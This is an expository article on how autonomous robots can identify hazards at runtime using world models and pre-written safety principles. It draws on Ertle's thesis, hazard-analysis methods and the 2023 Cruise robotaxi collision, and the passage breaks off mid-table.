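# Runtime hazard identification in autonomous robots with a world model and safety principles

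## Hazards and why some appear only during operation

In runtime hazard identification, a robot looks for dangers while it works, in addition to those its designers listed before delivery. This matters for autonomous robots, which choose their own actions in homes, warehouses and streets. One approach gives the robot a world model, which describes its surroundings and predicts how they change. The robot checks this model against general rules about danger, called safety principles. *Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects* (Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues, 2010) proposed this approach. More recent systems take the hazard knowledge from language models or learn the world model from data.

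*Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots* (Ertle, 2013), a doctoral thesis, illustrates the problem with a service robot told to bring the dishes to the sink. The robot looks for a free surface nearby and puts the dishes on the flat ceramic stove top. One cooking plate is still hot, and the dishes include a plastic salad bowl. Polypropylene, a likely material for such a bowl, melts at about 130 °C and ignites on its own at about 350 °C. The bowl may give off toxic vapour or start to burn, and in the worst case the fire spreads to the house. The robot recognised the dishes, moved them without a collision and left them beside the sink, as its specification required, so the hazard arose without any malfunction.

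ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery safety, distinguishes between a hazard, a hazardous situation and harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to robots that take orders through a language model. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the hot plate. A hazardous situation is a state of the world that exposes someone to a hazard. For household robots, it makes sense to include exposure of property, since a fire can also damage the kitchen. Harm is the injury or damage that may follow. The plate is a hazard for as long as it stays hot, but the hazardous situation begins only when the robot lets go of the bowl, and someone may still smell the plastic in time to prevent harm.

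Risk combines the probability of an accident with its severity. Ertle and colleagues simply multiply the two:

$$\text{Risk} = S_{Acc} \cdot P_{Acc}$$

Severity and probability both range from 0 to 1, and a severity of 1 means the worst possible accident. If a kitchen fire had a severity of 0.8 and a probability of 0.05, its risk would be 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.

A hazard is different from a fault, an error or a malfunction. A fault is a defect, such as a cracked sensor or a wrong line of code. An error is the incorrect internal state that a fault can produce, such as a false distance reading. A malfunction is outward behaviour that departs from the specification. Any of these can occur without danger. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) point out in *Environmental Hazard Analysis* that an internal fault has no effect on safety if it does not change how the machine acts on the outside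 world. The bowl example shows that danger can also occur without a fault. Ertle and colleagues therefore object to an earlier method that treated a robot as safe so long as it had no faults, because a robot can meet its specification and still cause harm that the specification did not cover.

Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a presentation from Amazon Robotics, analyzes scenarios in which a mobile robot shares a warehouse floor with human pickers. In one, the workers wear yellow vests that were missing from the vision system's training data, and the robot fails to stop. In another, fifteen people and eight robots crowd the scene, and the total delay grows to 116 milliseconds even though every component stays within its own limits. These scenarios come from an analysis, not accident reports, but a search for a broken part would find nothing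 in either.

### Where the danger comes from

Ertle analyzes such cases using the hazard triangle of safety engineer Clifton Ericson. An accident requires a hazardous element (usually some store of energy), an initiating mechanism that releases it, and a target that is harmed. (Ericson calls the whole triangle a hazard, while the ISO vocabulary uses the word for the hazardous element alone.) Removing any one of the three prevents the accident, and factories have long relied on this. Limiting a robot arm's speed and force removes the hazardous element, a cage removes the target, and a device that detects an intruder and halts the arm removes the initiating mechanism. In the kitchen, the heat of the plate is the hazardous element, and the residents and their house are the target. The robot can hardly remove either, but it controls the initiating mechanism, which is its own decision about where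 to put the bowl.

Ertle then classifies hazards by whether a robot, a human or an object in the surroundings supplies each corner of the triangle. He excludes combinations in which the robot is the victim or no robot takes part, which leaves five classes.

| Class | Who or what holds the dangerous energy | Who or what releases it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-originated, robot-initiated | Robot | Robot, through a fault or a poor decision | An arm swings while gripping a knife |
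| Robot-originated, human-caused | Robot | Human | A user showers a robot that is cleaning the bathroom |
| Robot-originated, object-caused | Robot | Object | Something falls on the robot, or an induction cooker disturbs its electronics |
| Human-originated, robot-caused | Human | Robot | A robot crossing guard waves a pedestrian on and overlooks a car |
| Object-originated, robot-caused | Object | Robot | A robot leaves the stove on, or puts something flammable on it |

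By convention, whatever the robot grips counts as part of the robot, so the knife belongs in the top row. The stove case belongs in the bottom row because the bowl holds no dangerous energy of its own. Another of Ertle's scenarios, in which a robot waters a plant while a live power plug lies in the pot, belongs there too. In his third scenario, a robot picks up a plugged-in hairdryer beside a full basin, and if the hairdryer slips, the current can kill. Under the definitions this hazard is robot-originated, since the robot is holding the live appliance, yet Ertle presents it alongside the other two. In all three scenarios, the danger comes from contact between an object in the robot's hand and another object. Ertle calls this an object-interaction hazard.

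He could find no standard or research that dealt with objects that become hazardous only together. Robot safety research up to then had treated the robot as the source of the harmful energy. Engineers made arms lighter and joints more yielding, and computed danger indices to slow the robot near people. In 2010, Haddadin and colleagues measured what a knife or a screwdriver in a robot's grip does to a pig's body, but this was still a study of a robot striking a body. The draft of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, asked designers to consider hazardous objects, but not hazardous combinations of objects. The gap was understandable, since few robots of the time could pick up arbitrary household objects.

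The claim rests on Ertle's own reading of the literature, but Dogramadzi and colleagues in Bristol separately noticed something similar. They found that published analyses of a robotic walking aid and of a therapy robot for disabled children covered only hazards that arose within the robot's assigned task. They added that laboratories had removed most real hazards from the mock homes where they tested personal robots.

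*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes physical from semantic safety. Physical safety means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of forbidden physical states, such as collisions, falls, dropped loads and excessive force. Engineers can specify these states, and decades of work in control theory show how to avoid them. Semantic safety concerns common-sense constraints that depend on what things are and what people do with them. For example, a robot should not leave plastic on a stove or a blanket on a space heater, serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, or hand a whole blueberry to a one-year-old.

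Sinha and colleagues describe a spectrum rather than a sharp border, with two axes, how far the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to arrive. The bowl lies well towards the semantic end on both. The robot cannot detect the hazard from the bowl's coordinates alone; it has to know that the bowl is plastic and that the flat surface under it is a stove. The fire may start after the robot has left the room. Obi and colleagues call such delayed hazards "consequential", where an action looks safe in itself but leaves a dangerous state behind. These distinctions do not replace Ertle's five classes, which sort hazards by where the energy and the trigger lie. The newer scheme sorts them by what a robot must understand to notice them, which is the harder question for runtime identification.

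### Listing hazards before delivery

Dogramadzi and colleagues explain that manufacturers in Britain and much of Europe must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If harm still occurs, the manufacturer must show that it was not foreseeable, that further safeguards were not practicable, or that the matter was outside its responsibility. Engineers therefore list hazards early in the design, usually by applying a set of guidewords to each of the machine's functions. With one such set, called SHARD, they consider what would follow if a function failed to happen, happened when it shouldn't, happened too early or too late, or delivered a value that was obviously or subtly wrong.

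The Bristol group tried SHARD on a robot waiter in six sessions between April and June 2011. The guidewords turned up plenty of internal errors, such as the arm driving into the table or the gripper letting a cup slip. But the team kept returning to the question of what else might be in the room, which the guidewords did not help them answer. A robot rushing across a café does little damage if it hits a chair but a great deal if it hits a child. The team came to separate mission interactions, which are part of the robot's job, from non-mission interactions, which it has to cope with merely because it shares a space with other things. They suspected that the second group was much larger. They had also specified that the waiter would handle all drinks alike, with no special behaviour for hot ones, which excluded one object hazard from the analysis before it began.

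Their remedy, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, starts from the robot's surroundings. Analysts first consider background features (terrain, surfaces, ambient conditions), then obstacles and simple objects, sorted by shape into points, lines, surfaces and volumes, and then agents such as automatic doors, pets and people. For each item, they ask how the robot might interact with it, how the interaction could go wrong and what would prevent that.

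The trials were small. A four-person group spent less than two hours on the waiter and needed the inventors' guidance to finish. The fullest application, to a guide robot for a care home, came from one student's brainstorming, not from a visit to a care home. The student listed cookers under point-like obstacles, as a source of chemicals and odour, but did not mention heat. The worksheet also pairs the robot with only one feature at a time, so it has no obvious row for a danger that arises between two features, such as a bowl and a cooker. An alert analyst could still add that danger, but the method would not prompt them to.

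A more recent procedure, from the University of York, is *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). Designers first define an operational domain model, which describes where and under what conditions the robot may act on its own. A model that lists only "walls" leaves out that some are translucent and that some laser sensors cannot detect those, and one that lists only "people" leaves out the difference between adults and children. But too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable.

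Designers next write down operating scenarios and examine every point where the robot must make a decision. For a robot that meets an object in its path, they list the combinations of the true state of the world (object there or not), what the robot believes, and its options (carry on, slow down, go round, or stop). The worst cases are those where the robot carries on into an object, whether or not it has noticed it. Designers then record each hazardous scenario in a fixed form that gives what the robot is doing, the relevant state of the environment, and the decision. The stove case would fit this form, since the robot is delivering dishes, there is a hot plate under the nearest free surface, and the robot decides to set the bowl down, but a designer would have to think of the case first.

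### Why the list stays incomplete

The case for identifying hazards at runtime depends on an argument, pieced together from these works, that no such list can be complete for an open environment.

1. A hazard list covers only the situations its writers described, either singly or as members of a class.
2. In an open environment there are too many situations to describe singly. Hawkins and colleagues concede this for an urban street, and Sinha and colleagues for semantic constraints. A home with 300 kinds of object, to pick a number, already contains 44,850 pairs, before anyone asks which of them are hot, wet, live or open.
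3. Whether a given pair is dangerous depends on circumstances that hold only at the time, such as whether the plate is on and how far away the bowl stands.
4. The environment does not hold still after the analysis ends. The manufacturer ships the robot to any household that buys it, the household brings in new things, and the robot may learn new behaviour.
5. So the robot will sooner or later enter hazardous situations that nobody listed.

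The opening premise is weakest in its claim about classes, because a list of classes can be complete even if a list of instances cannot. Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that the classes in their survey are complete because everything is either background or object, and every object looks like a point, a line, a surface or a volume. They are right, but this only makes the set of headings complete. They accept that there is no formal guarantee of finding every hazard, and they leave the instances to the analysts' knowledge and intuition. Classes based on physical behaviour cover unforeseen instances better than classes based on shape, because a rule about plastics and heat sources applies even to bowls that no analyst pictured.

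The same argument applies to safety principles, which are also a list written before operation. Ertle admits that a robot's initial safety knowledge is unlikely to be complete. Obi and colleagues admit the same of their library of hazard templates, and have the robot stop and refer to its user when a danger fits no template. Designers who use runtime checking must therefore still anticipate hazards, but as general relations between kinds of things rather than as particular situations. The robot must then work out when those relations hold.

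Hazards that come from an open environment can be reduced by restricting where the robot operates. Driverless trains and factory robots work this way, and the York guidance makes the restriction explicit through its operational domain model. The warehouse in Negri's analysis is an indoor floor with a structured layout, a top speed of 2 metres per second, lighting between 1,000 and 10,000 lux and at most 40 robots to a zone. Where one organisation controls the site, restriction is a strong option and probably a better first step than any sophisticated monitor. Ertle and colleagues dismiss it too quickly when they ask why a robot would need autonomy at all in a fully analysed environment, because a warehouse robot still needs a good deal of autonomy.

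Restricting a robot's operating domain reduces the number of unidentified scenarios but does not eliminate them. Hawkins and colleagues say that such scenarios can remain inside the defined domain, and they ask for systems resilient enough to cope with them. In one of Negri's scenarios, the colour of the warehouse lighting drifts over three months and the robot's perception accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% without triggering an alarm. Restriction helps even less in a home, because the residents decide what stands on the stove. A maker could bar the robot from the kitchen, but then it could not bring the dishes to the sink.

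### From dynamic risk assessment to the 2010 proposal

The idea of letting a machine judge risk for itself predates the 2010 paper, and Ertle traces it to two sources. Andrzej Wardziński argued in 2006, and more fully in 2008, that an autonomous system should estimate the risk of its present situation and of those that may follow, as part of understanding its circumstances. He called this dynamic risk assessment and built on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, a concept from the study of human operators such as pilots. Seward, Pace and Agate (2007) proposed a related approach, which Ertle describes as risk self-evaluation.

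Both broke with the usual design, in which each detected danger triggers its own fixed countermeasure. Wardziński objected that such rules interact in a complex system, and that the interactions may become unmanageable or wrong. For example, backing away from a person could take a robot towards a staircase, so that two sensible rules together produce a bad result. The alternative is to separate detection from reaction. The robot expresses every danger as a number, then considers all the numbers when choosing an action. Ertle remarks that neither Wardziński nor Endsley explained how a machine should predict the future situations whose risk it has to assess.

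Ertle, Gamrad, Voos and Söffker filled that gap using an existing cognitive architecture, a software framework for perception, learning and planning. Their proposal has four parts. The world model represents the current situation and the effects of the robot's possible actions. The safety principles are general rules, each with a premise that detects a hazard in a situation and a conclusion that computes the risk. For prediction, the robot expands the action space, the set of future situations it could reach, linked by the actions that lead to them, and applies the principles to each situation. In risk-aware planning, it then looks for a route to the goal that avoids situations of unacceptable risk. In the kitchen, the robot would foresee the bowl on the stove, find a principle that applies, compute the risk and put the dishes on the counter. They also called for a measure of how good the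 whole risk evaluation is, which is very important if the principles are incomplete. Their 2010 demonstration ran only in simulation; Ertle's thesis later added an experiment with a real robot.

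## The robot's internal world model

The 2010 proposal applies its safety principles to the robot's world model, so everything the robot can find out about danger depends on what this model contains. One part of a world model describes which objects are nearby, where they are and what condition they are in. The other part predicts how a possible action would change that description. Together, they let a robot holding a plastic bowl examine the consequences of letting go before it does so.

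Several things resemble a world model but lack one of its parts. A raw sensor reading, such as 0.4 metres from a laser scanner, isn't linked to an object and doesn't predict anything. A map records where the walls or lanes are and can form part of the description, but it provides no way to predict what happens next. A planner chooses a sequence of actions and needs a world model to compare the possible sequences. A language model may well have learned the general fact that plastic melts on a hot stove, but the robot still has to know that the object in its gripper is plastic and that this stove plate is hot now.

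Ertle also counts a robot as having an environment of its own only if it can adapt its internal representation to what is around it. An industrial arm that carries screws from a rack to a chassis along a stored path in a car factory cannot do this. An observer can tell the arm, the screws and the chassis apart, but in the arm's controller they are all fixed parts of one program. The arm would follow the same path even if somebody left a lit candle on the chassis.

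### Situations and operators

Ertle and colleagues describe the world in symbols, using a method called Situation-Operator-Modeling that co-author Dirk Söffker set out in 2001. The method breaks events into situations, which each describe one moment, and operators, which turn one situation into another. Operators cover the robot's own actions as well as changes it doesn't cause, such as a person walking in.

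Each situation contains characteristics and relations. A characteristic is a single fact, which may be a number, a word or a true-or-false value. A relation is a function that links characteristics, such as one that computes a distance from two positions. Each operator has a function, which specifies the change it makes, and explicit assumptions, which must hold before it applies. It also has implicit assumptions, which include the constraints that tie the explicit assumptions to the change.

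In the kitchen, the first situation might record that the gripped object is a bowl, that its material is plastic, that the nearest free surface is the stove top, and that the hotplate there is at 300 °C. A relation gives the distance from bowl to hotplate as 60 centimetres. The operator "put down" has two explicit assumptions, that the robot is holding something and that a flat, free surface is within reach. The stove top satisfies the second assumption, so the operator applies. Its function produces a second situation in which the bowl is on the hotplate, the gripper is empty, and the distance is zero. A rule that detects plastic close to strong heat matches only this second situation, which is still a prediction.

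A symbolic model is well suited to questions about combinations, such as whether any reachable situation puts one kind of thing next to another. People can also read the answer, because every characteristic has a name. But the model can't predict how soon a heated bowl will soften unless someone adds a relation for heating. The method allows this, since a relation may be a differential equation.

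Ertle and colleagues assess the risk of situations rather than operators, so an action counts as dangerous if it leads to a hazardous situation. This keeps the rules simple, but it works only if the danger appears in some predicted situation. The bowl example meets this condition because the danger lies in where the bowl ends up. However, an arm that swings a knife past someone's face may start and finish in harmless positions. Ertle doubts that a robot can foresee every risky circumstance of a complex movement, and wants a higher level of the system to monitor such movements as they happen.

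The thesis also distinguishes measured, derived and focused situations. Measured characteristics come from the sensors, and the designer decides which ones exist. Derived characteristics result from relations, for example "hot" from a temperature above some threshold, and the robot can learn new ones. The focused situation contains what an attention module selects for the current problem. The robot can therefore miss a hazard such as a hot plate because it has no thermometer, because it has no relation that turns 300 °C into "hot", or because its attention module discards plate temperatures while the robot is carrying dishes.

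### Physics simulators

A physics simulator stores shapes, masses, positions, velocities and friction, whereas the symbolic model stores named facts. It repeatedly applies equations of motion over small time steps to predict what will happen. A robot can use one to predict whether a stack of plates will topple, how far a dropped cup will roll, or how hard a moving arm would hit someone.

For the bowl and the stove, an ordinary simulator of solid bodies gives a reassuring result. The bowl settles on a flat surface and stays there, because nothing in the equations concerns heat. If the designers add heat, the prediction becomes more informative than the symbolic one. Suppose the bowl warms at a rate proportional to the difference between its own temperature and the plate's:

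$$T(t) = T_{plate} - (T_{plate} - T_0)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

If a plate is at 300 °C and a bowl starts at 20 °C with a time constant τ of 60 seconds (illustrative values), the bowl reaches its melting point of 130 °C after about 30 seconds. After 10 seconds it is at 63 °C, so the robot would still have time to lift it off. The robot has to obtain the values behind these predictions, and the time constant is not marked on the bowl.

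### Latent world models

In a latent world model, nobody writes down the characteristics or the equations. A neural network trained on recordings compresses the sensor data $o_t$ into a list of numbers $z_t$, the latent code. A second network takes the code and a proposed action $a_t$ and predicts the next code:

$$z_t = \text{encode}(o_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = \text{predict}(z_t, a_t)$$

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how research has since moved from these compact models to generative ones, which produce images or 3D scenes of the predicted future.

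In the kitchen example, the code summarises the camera's view of the bowl and stove, and the action is to release the bowl. The predicted code has no entry labelled "plastic" or "hot", so a rule written in words can't be applied to it directly. Designers have to train another component that turns the code into a risk estimate or back into an image. The robot can then compare the predicted future with those that went badly in the training data. This comparison can pick up warning signs that no one thought to name, such as the look of plastic as it begins to sag, provided that the recordings contain them.

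The main worry is that the compression may discard signs of a hazard. Training usually rewards a network for predicting or reproducing its input accurately. On a ceramic stove top, the only visible sign of leftover heat may be a small lamp. A lamp that takes up 5 by 5 pixels of a 640 by 480 image is 0.008% of the picture, so the network can drop it with hardly any loss of accuracy. Ma and colleagues argue that such objectives may suppress the evidence a decision depends on. In their driving example, a car is about to turn left across traffic. The road will most likely be clear, but the less likely possibility that a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction may determine whether the car can safely accelerate.

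Their remedy is to change what the network learns to predict:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{dyn} + \lambda_v \mathcal{L}_{value} + \lambda_r \mathcal{L}_{risk} + \lambda_m \mathcal{L}_{rec}$$

The first term measures errors in predicting how the scene changes. The others measure errors in estimating the value of the outcome, the risk, and the margin left for recovery, and the λ weights set the relative importance of each term. A network that lost information about the lamp would now estimate risk less accurately and be penalized for it. So far this is a conceptual framework. It also requires training data that a person or another system has already labeled for risk, so it still depends on the designers' knowledge of hazards, which now enters through the labels.

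### Four relations between model and world

Ertle takes a scheme for the quality of a robot's information from Wand and Wang's *Anchoring Data Quality Dimensions in Ontological Foundations* (1994). The scheme compares the possible states of the world with those of an information system. It comes from research on business information systems, and *Intrinsic data quality dimensions* (Haug, 2024) describes it as highly influential in that field.

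In a proper representation, each relevant state of the world has its own state in the model, and the robot can work back from the model to the world. A thermometer that sets the plate's entry to "hot" or "cold" does this for temperature. An incomplete representation lacks a state for something that can occur. A robot with no gas sensor and no characteristic for gas in its model cannot record a leak at the cooker. In an ambiguous representation, different states of the world lead to the same state in the model. A robot that senses only the dial's position will list a plate as "off" whether someone turned it off yesterday or a minute ago, though the plate can melt the bowl only in the second case. A meaningless state has no counterpart in the world, as when the model places the same bowl both in the gripper and on the counter. The robot might then raise an alarm about a bowl that does not exist.

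In a working robot, incompleteness tends to turn into ambiguity because the robot always has some description of the kitchen. If that description leaves out gas, it is the same whether or not there is a leak. As Ertle presents it, the scheme does not cover cases where the model can represent the right state but the robot settles on a wrong one, for instance because it mistakes a plastic bowl for a ceramic one.

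### What no rule can find

Ambiguity sets a limit on any method that applies rules to a world model. Let $w$ be a state of the world and $m(w)$ the robot's description of it. A safety principle $P$ computes the risk from the description alone, so its result is $P(m(w))$. Now let $w_1$ be the kitchen with a hot plate and $w_2$ the same kitchen with a cold one, and suppose that the robot knows only that the dial is at zero. Then

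$$m(w_1) = m(w_2) \;\Rightarrow\; P(m(w_1)) = P(m(w_2))$$

The robot's description is the same in both kitchens, so the rule has to give the same answer in both. It either raises a false alarm about the cold plate or misses the hot one. Better rules, or more of them, would not help, since the argument holds for every function of the description. Predicting further ahead would not help either, because the robot computes its predictions from the same description. So no rule applied to the description can identify a hazard that makes no difference to it.

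Ertle and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot consider phenomena that no sensor or other input captures. Ma and colleagues reach the same conclusion for learned models. Once the learned state has lost a feature such as an escape route, a risk score added later cannot reliably reconstruct it, and better calibrated probabilities do not restore it.

The limit applies only where nothing in the description indicates the hazard. A steaming pan may still show that a plate is hot when the robot cannot measure the plate's temperature. The robot can also go and look, which changes the description. Designers can accept false alarms, and Ertle suggests treating every stove as a potential heat source whether it is on or off, partly because someone might switch it on later. Or they can give the model an entry for what the robot does not know, such as "temperature unknown", and write rules that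 respond to it.

### The two assumptions of 2010

Ertle and colleagues set these difficulties aside by assuming that all underlying processes are free of faults and failures, and that the representation of the relevant environment is complete. They admit that these assumptions are not trivial. The later thesis keeps much of the second one. It assumes an object recognition system that recognises every object present quickly enough and supplies each one's identity, position, pose and size, along with a confidence value.

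Without the first assumption, the robot may apply a correct rule to a wrong value. If the thermometer sticks at 20 °C, the description contains a cold plate, the heat rule does not match, and the robot puts the bowl down. The planner and the safety principles use the same model, so a single fault affects both. While a plan runs, the 2010 architecture compares its model with sensor readings, its only information about the world, and can revise the model where the two differ. In this case the model predicts a cold plate and the thermometer also reads cold, so the comparison finds no difference.

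Without the second assumption, the rules may have nothing to match. Suppose the recognition system reports the stove but not the bowl, or reports the bowl without its material. The premise about plastic then fails, and the result is the same as if the check had found the situation safe. This failure is harder to detect than a broken thermometer, because self-tests and duplicate sensors are designed to catch broken components, and here every component may be working as designed.

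### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows what can happen when a machine acts on a world model that is missing a person. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated the driverless taxi, which was carrying no passengers. The taxi did not use safety principles like Ertle's, but it tracked objects, predicted their paths and planned accordingly. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the collision at Cruise's request, and Cruise (2024) filed the partly redacted analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the published timelines and judged the car more harshly than Exponent did.

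The taxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when their light turned green. A pedestrian crossing against her signal had walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. The times below are measured from the moment the taxi touched her.

| Seconds | What happened | What the taxi's model contained |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The pedestrian approaches the junction | A correctly classified pedestrian |
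| −4.8 | She is about to stop in the Nissan's lane | Predicted paths for her and the Nissan that are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | A prediction that neither will enter the taxi's path |
| −2.0 | The Nissan carries her along | No steady track of her, only intermittent detections |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane while the taxi is 21.5 feet from the point of contact | An object that the software cannot track accurately |
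| −0.25 | The taxi, at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer | Occupied space ahead |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph | A collision, wrongly located at the side |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops | A stopping place that does not count as acceptable |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off and drags her | No tracked person |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest about 20 feet further on | No tracked person |

To locate the impact, the software used the positions of objects it had tracked just beforehand. At that moment, the laser scanners detected only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the next lane, and not most of her body, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the programmed response to this side collision was to pull over in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so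 the software rejected the spot and the taxi drove on, reaching 7.7 mph.

Exponent's analysis in the Cruise filing identified no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. On that evidence, and leaving aside the mislabelled map, the taxi met the first of the 2010 assumptions but failed the second in more than one way. Before the Nissan struck, the model contained both road users and their predicted paths, but the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the taxi's own. In Söffker's terms, the model had the characteristics but lacked the relation between them. At the impact, the model had a state for a frontal collision, but the taxi entered the state for a side collision. Afterwards, the model contained no person under the car, although a side camera showed her lower legs throughout and the software briefly detected them. A principle that forbade driving with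 a person beneath the car would therefore have had nothing in the model to match.

The two accounts differ on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent considers that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It calculates that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision, but she had only just landed in the lane by then, which left no time to recognise her. Koopman has a stronger case about the seconds before that, when the taxi sped up from about 15 to 17.6 mph while she stood in a traffic lane with the Nissan heading towards her. Checking the two predicted paths could have given a warning almost five seconds before contact. Koopman also advises readers to assume that the published reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

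The woman's body resisted the taxi's motion, and the rotation of the left rear wheel drifted out of step with the others. A monitor for vehicle malfunctions, which had no information about any person, detected the difference 5.8 seconds after contact and stopped the taxi. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

The taxi's model still contained enough information for a more cautious rule. The software had registered a collision, and when choosing its response it treated every object, classified or not, as a vulnerable road user unless it was a motor vehicle or another large object. The taxi therefore had grounds to assume that it had hit a person, but it was not reliably tracking where that person was. Koopman argues that an automated car in this position should stay where it is until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone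 who may be underneath, and should wait briefly for remote staff to assess the scene. The taxi had waited a twentieth of a second. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software, which was running on 950 vehicles. According to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Cruise said the taxi would have remained stationary with the updated version.

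## Safety principles written before operation

A robot with a good world model can identify the plastic bowl it is holding and the hot plate below, but it also needs the information that the two are dangerous together. In the 2010 proposal, this information comes from safety principles, which engineers write before the robot goes into service.

Ertle rejects letting the robot learn the principles from experience as a starting point. A robot without safety knowledge has to get into hazardous situations before it can learn to avoid them. Engineers may also find it hard to inspect what the robot has learned, which is a problem because the manufacturer has to document that its product meets the relevant standards. Engineers can read a written rule, test it and copy it to another robot.

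### Premise and conclusion

Ertle defines a safety principle as "a rule for generating a quantitative risk statement about an assessed situation". Each principle concerns one hazard, although that hazard may have several causes. The premise is a quick test for whether the hazard is present at all. It usually looks for two objects in the same situation, one that the robot can grasp and one in the surroundings, and it describes them by their attributes. If the premise holds, the conclusion computes the risk from further details of the situation. For the bowl and the stove, the principle has this form:

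$$\text{plastic} \wedge \text{strong heat source} \;\rightarrow\; \text{risk} = f_{acc}(C_q)\cdot f_{sev}(C_r)$$

Here $f_{acc}$ gives the probability of an accident and $f_{sev}$ its severity. $C_q$ and $C_r$ are the characteristics each function needs, such as the distance between the bowl and the plate. Either function can be as simple as a threshold or as complicated as a neural network, so engineers can use an existing method, such as a collision danger index, in a principle.

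A directive rule such as "If the distance is below the threshold, back off" both detects a danger and specifies the response. The plastic-and-heat principle only returns a number, and the planner chooses the action. This is consistent with Wardziński's separation of detection from reaction.

A safety principle describes objects by their attributes rather than by name, so a principle about plastic applies to a new object as soon as someone records that the object is plastic. A rule such as "Never put the salad bowl on the stove" would miss a plastic toy and needlessly cover a metal salad bowl. Ertle does let a premise name an object where no attribute explains the danger, and one of his rule sets has a principle for a gun near a person. Principles based on attributes depend on how well someone has filled in the object lists. If the entry for a spatula leaves out its plastic handle, the principle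 about plastic will not apply to it.

### From pairs of objects to general rules

Ertle's procedure for writing principles begins with a matrix. The columns list the objects that the robot may grasp, and the rows list everything that may be around it. Each cell pairs two objects, such as the bowl and the stove, whereas the Bristol group's worksheet paired the robot with one feature at a time. Every cell starts marked as hazardous, and the analysts remove a mark only if they can find no harmful interaction. Ertle's example has 15 rows and 9 columns, or 135 pairs, and the stove remains marked as hazardous with all nine graspable objects.

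The matrix grows quickly. If a robot may grasp 50 of the 300 kinds of object in a home, the analysts must consider 15,000 cells. Ertle suggests sorting the objects into categories and checking those first. A matrix of pairs also cannot show a danger that needs three objects. For example, an extension lead may safely carry one heater but overheat with two, yet the analysts would leave none of these pairs marked as dangerous.

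For each remaining mark, the analysts describe the hazard and the possible accident in words. The bowl on the stove gets two entries, toxic vapour and a house fire, because plastic gives off vapour and starts to burn under different conditions. The analysts then identify the causal factor, which is what makes the pair dangerous. For the bowl and the stove, it is plastic too close to a strong source of heat. For a watering can and a power plug, it is liquid reaching a device with a dangerous voltage.

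Analysts use a rough score to decide which hazards need a principle. Ertle multiplies likelihood, on a scale from 1 to 16, by consequence, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. Toxic vapour scores 8 × 100 = 800, which counts as "not desired". A house fire is less likely but worse, and its score of 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 is "non-acceptable". Both need treatment, so the analysts check whether an existing principle covers the causal factor. If none does, they write a new premise and define any attributes it needs.

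They must then choose what the robot should measure. Ertle lists seven candidates for the stove, including the distance to the plate, the position of the knobs, the heat indicator lamp, an infrared temperature reading, the time of exposure and the assumption that every stove is hot. He rates each candidate for effort and reliability, and combinations of candidates for how well they cover the hazard. The knobs and the lamp rate poorly for reliability, while an infrared sensor is reliable but may require extra hardware. Of four combinations, distance with the assumption of heat scores highest, at 14, so the preferred principle does not measure heat. Distance with a temperature sensor and exposure time scores 11.

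These scores are the analyst's judgements, and another analyst could weight them differently. They are useful as a record of the choice, because someone who later finds the rule too strict can see which measurements the designers left out and why.

### The plastic-and-heat principle in numbers

The last step is to find the risk function. Ertle proposes asking experts and illustrates the method with made-up answers for five imaginary experts. The experts are to assume that the plate is on, that nobody knows the exact type of plastic, and that conditions are unfavourable, with other objects nearby and the extractor hood running. They then estimate the probability of a house fire at seven distances between the plastic and the plate.

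At 0 cm the five estimates range from 0.05 to 0.15, with a mean of 0.10. Ertle does not use the mean. He takes an upper confidence bound, which lies further above the mean the more the experts disagree:

$$U = \bar{x} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of experts. For five experts and 99% confidence, $t$ is 3.747. At 0 cm the standard deviation is 0.05, so the bound is 0.10 + 3.747 × 0.05/√5 ≈ 0.184.

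The extra caution where experts disagree is sensible, but the bound covers only uncertainty about their average opinion, not errors they may all share. At 15 cm, all five experts give a probability of zero, so the standard deviation is zero and the bound adds no margin.

For severity, Ertle uses a scale on which an accident with several deaths gets the top mark, which becomes 1 after scaling. The risk of a fire is therefore equal to its probability. To cover distances between the seven points, he fits a curve and prints it as

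$$\text{risk}(d) = -3\cdot10^{-6}d^5 + 0.0001d^4 - 0.002d^3 + 0.0166d^2 - 0.0748d + 0.1836$$

for distances $d$ from 0 to 15 cm. Beyond 15 cm he sets the risk to zero. The last column of the table puts the seven distances into this printed formula, a check that is not in the thesis.

| Distance (cm) | Mean estimate | 99% upper bound | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
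| 2.5 | 0.048 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.043 | 0.028 |
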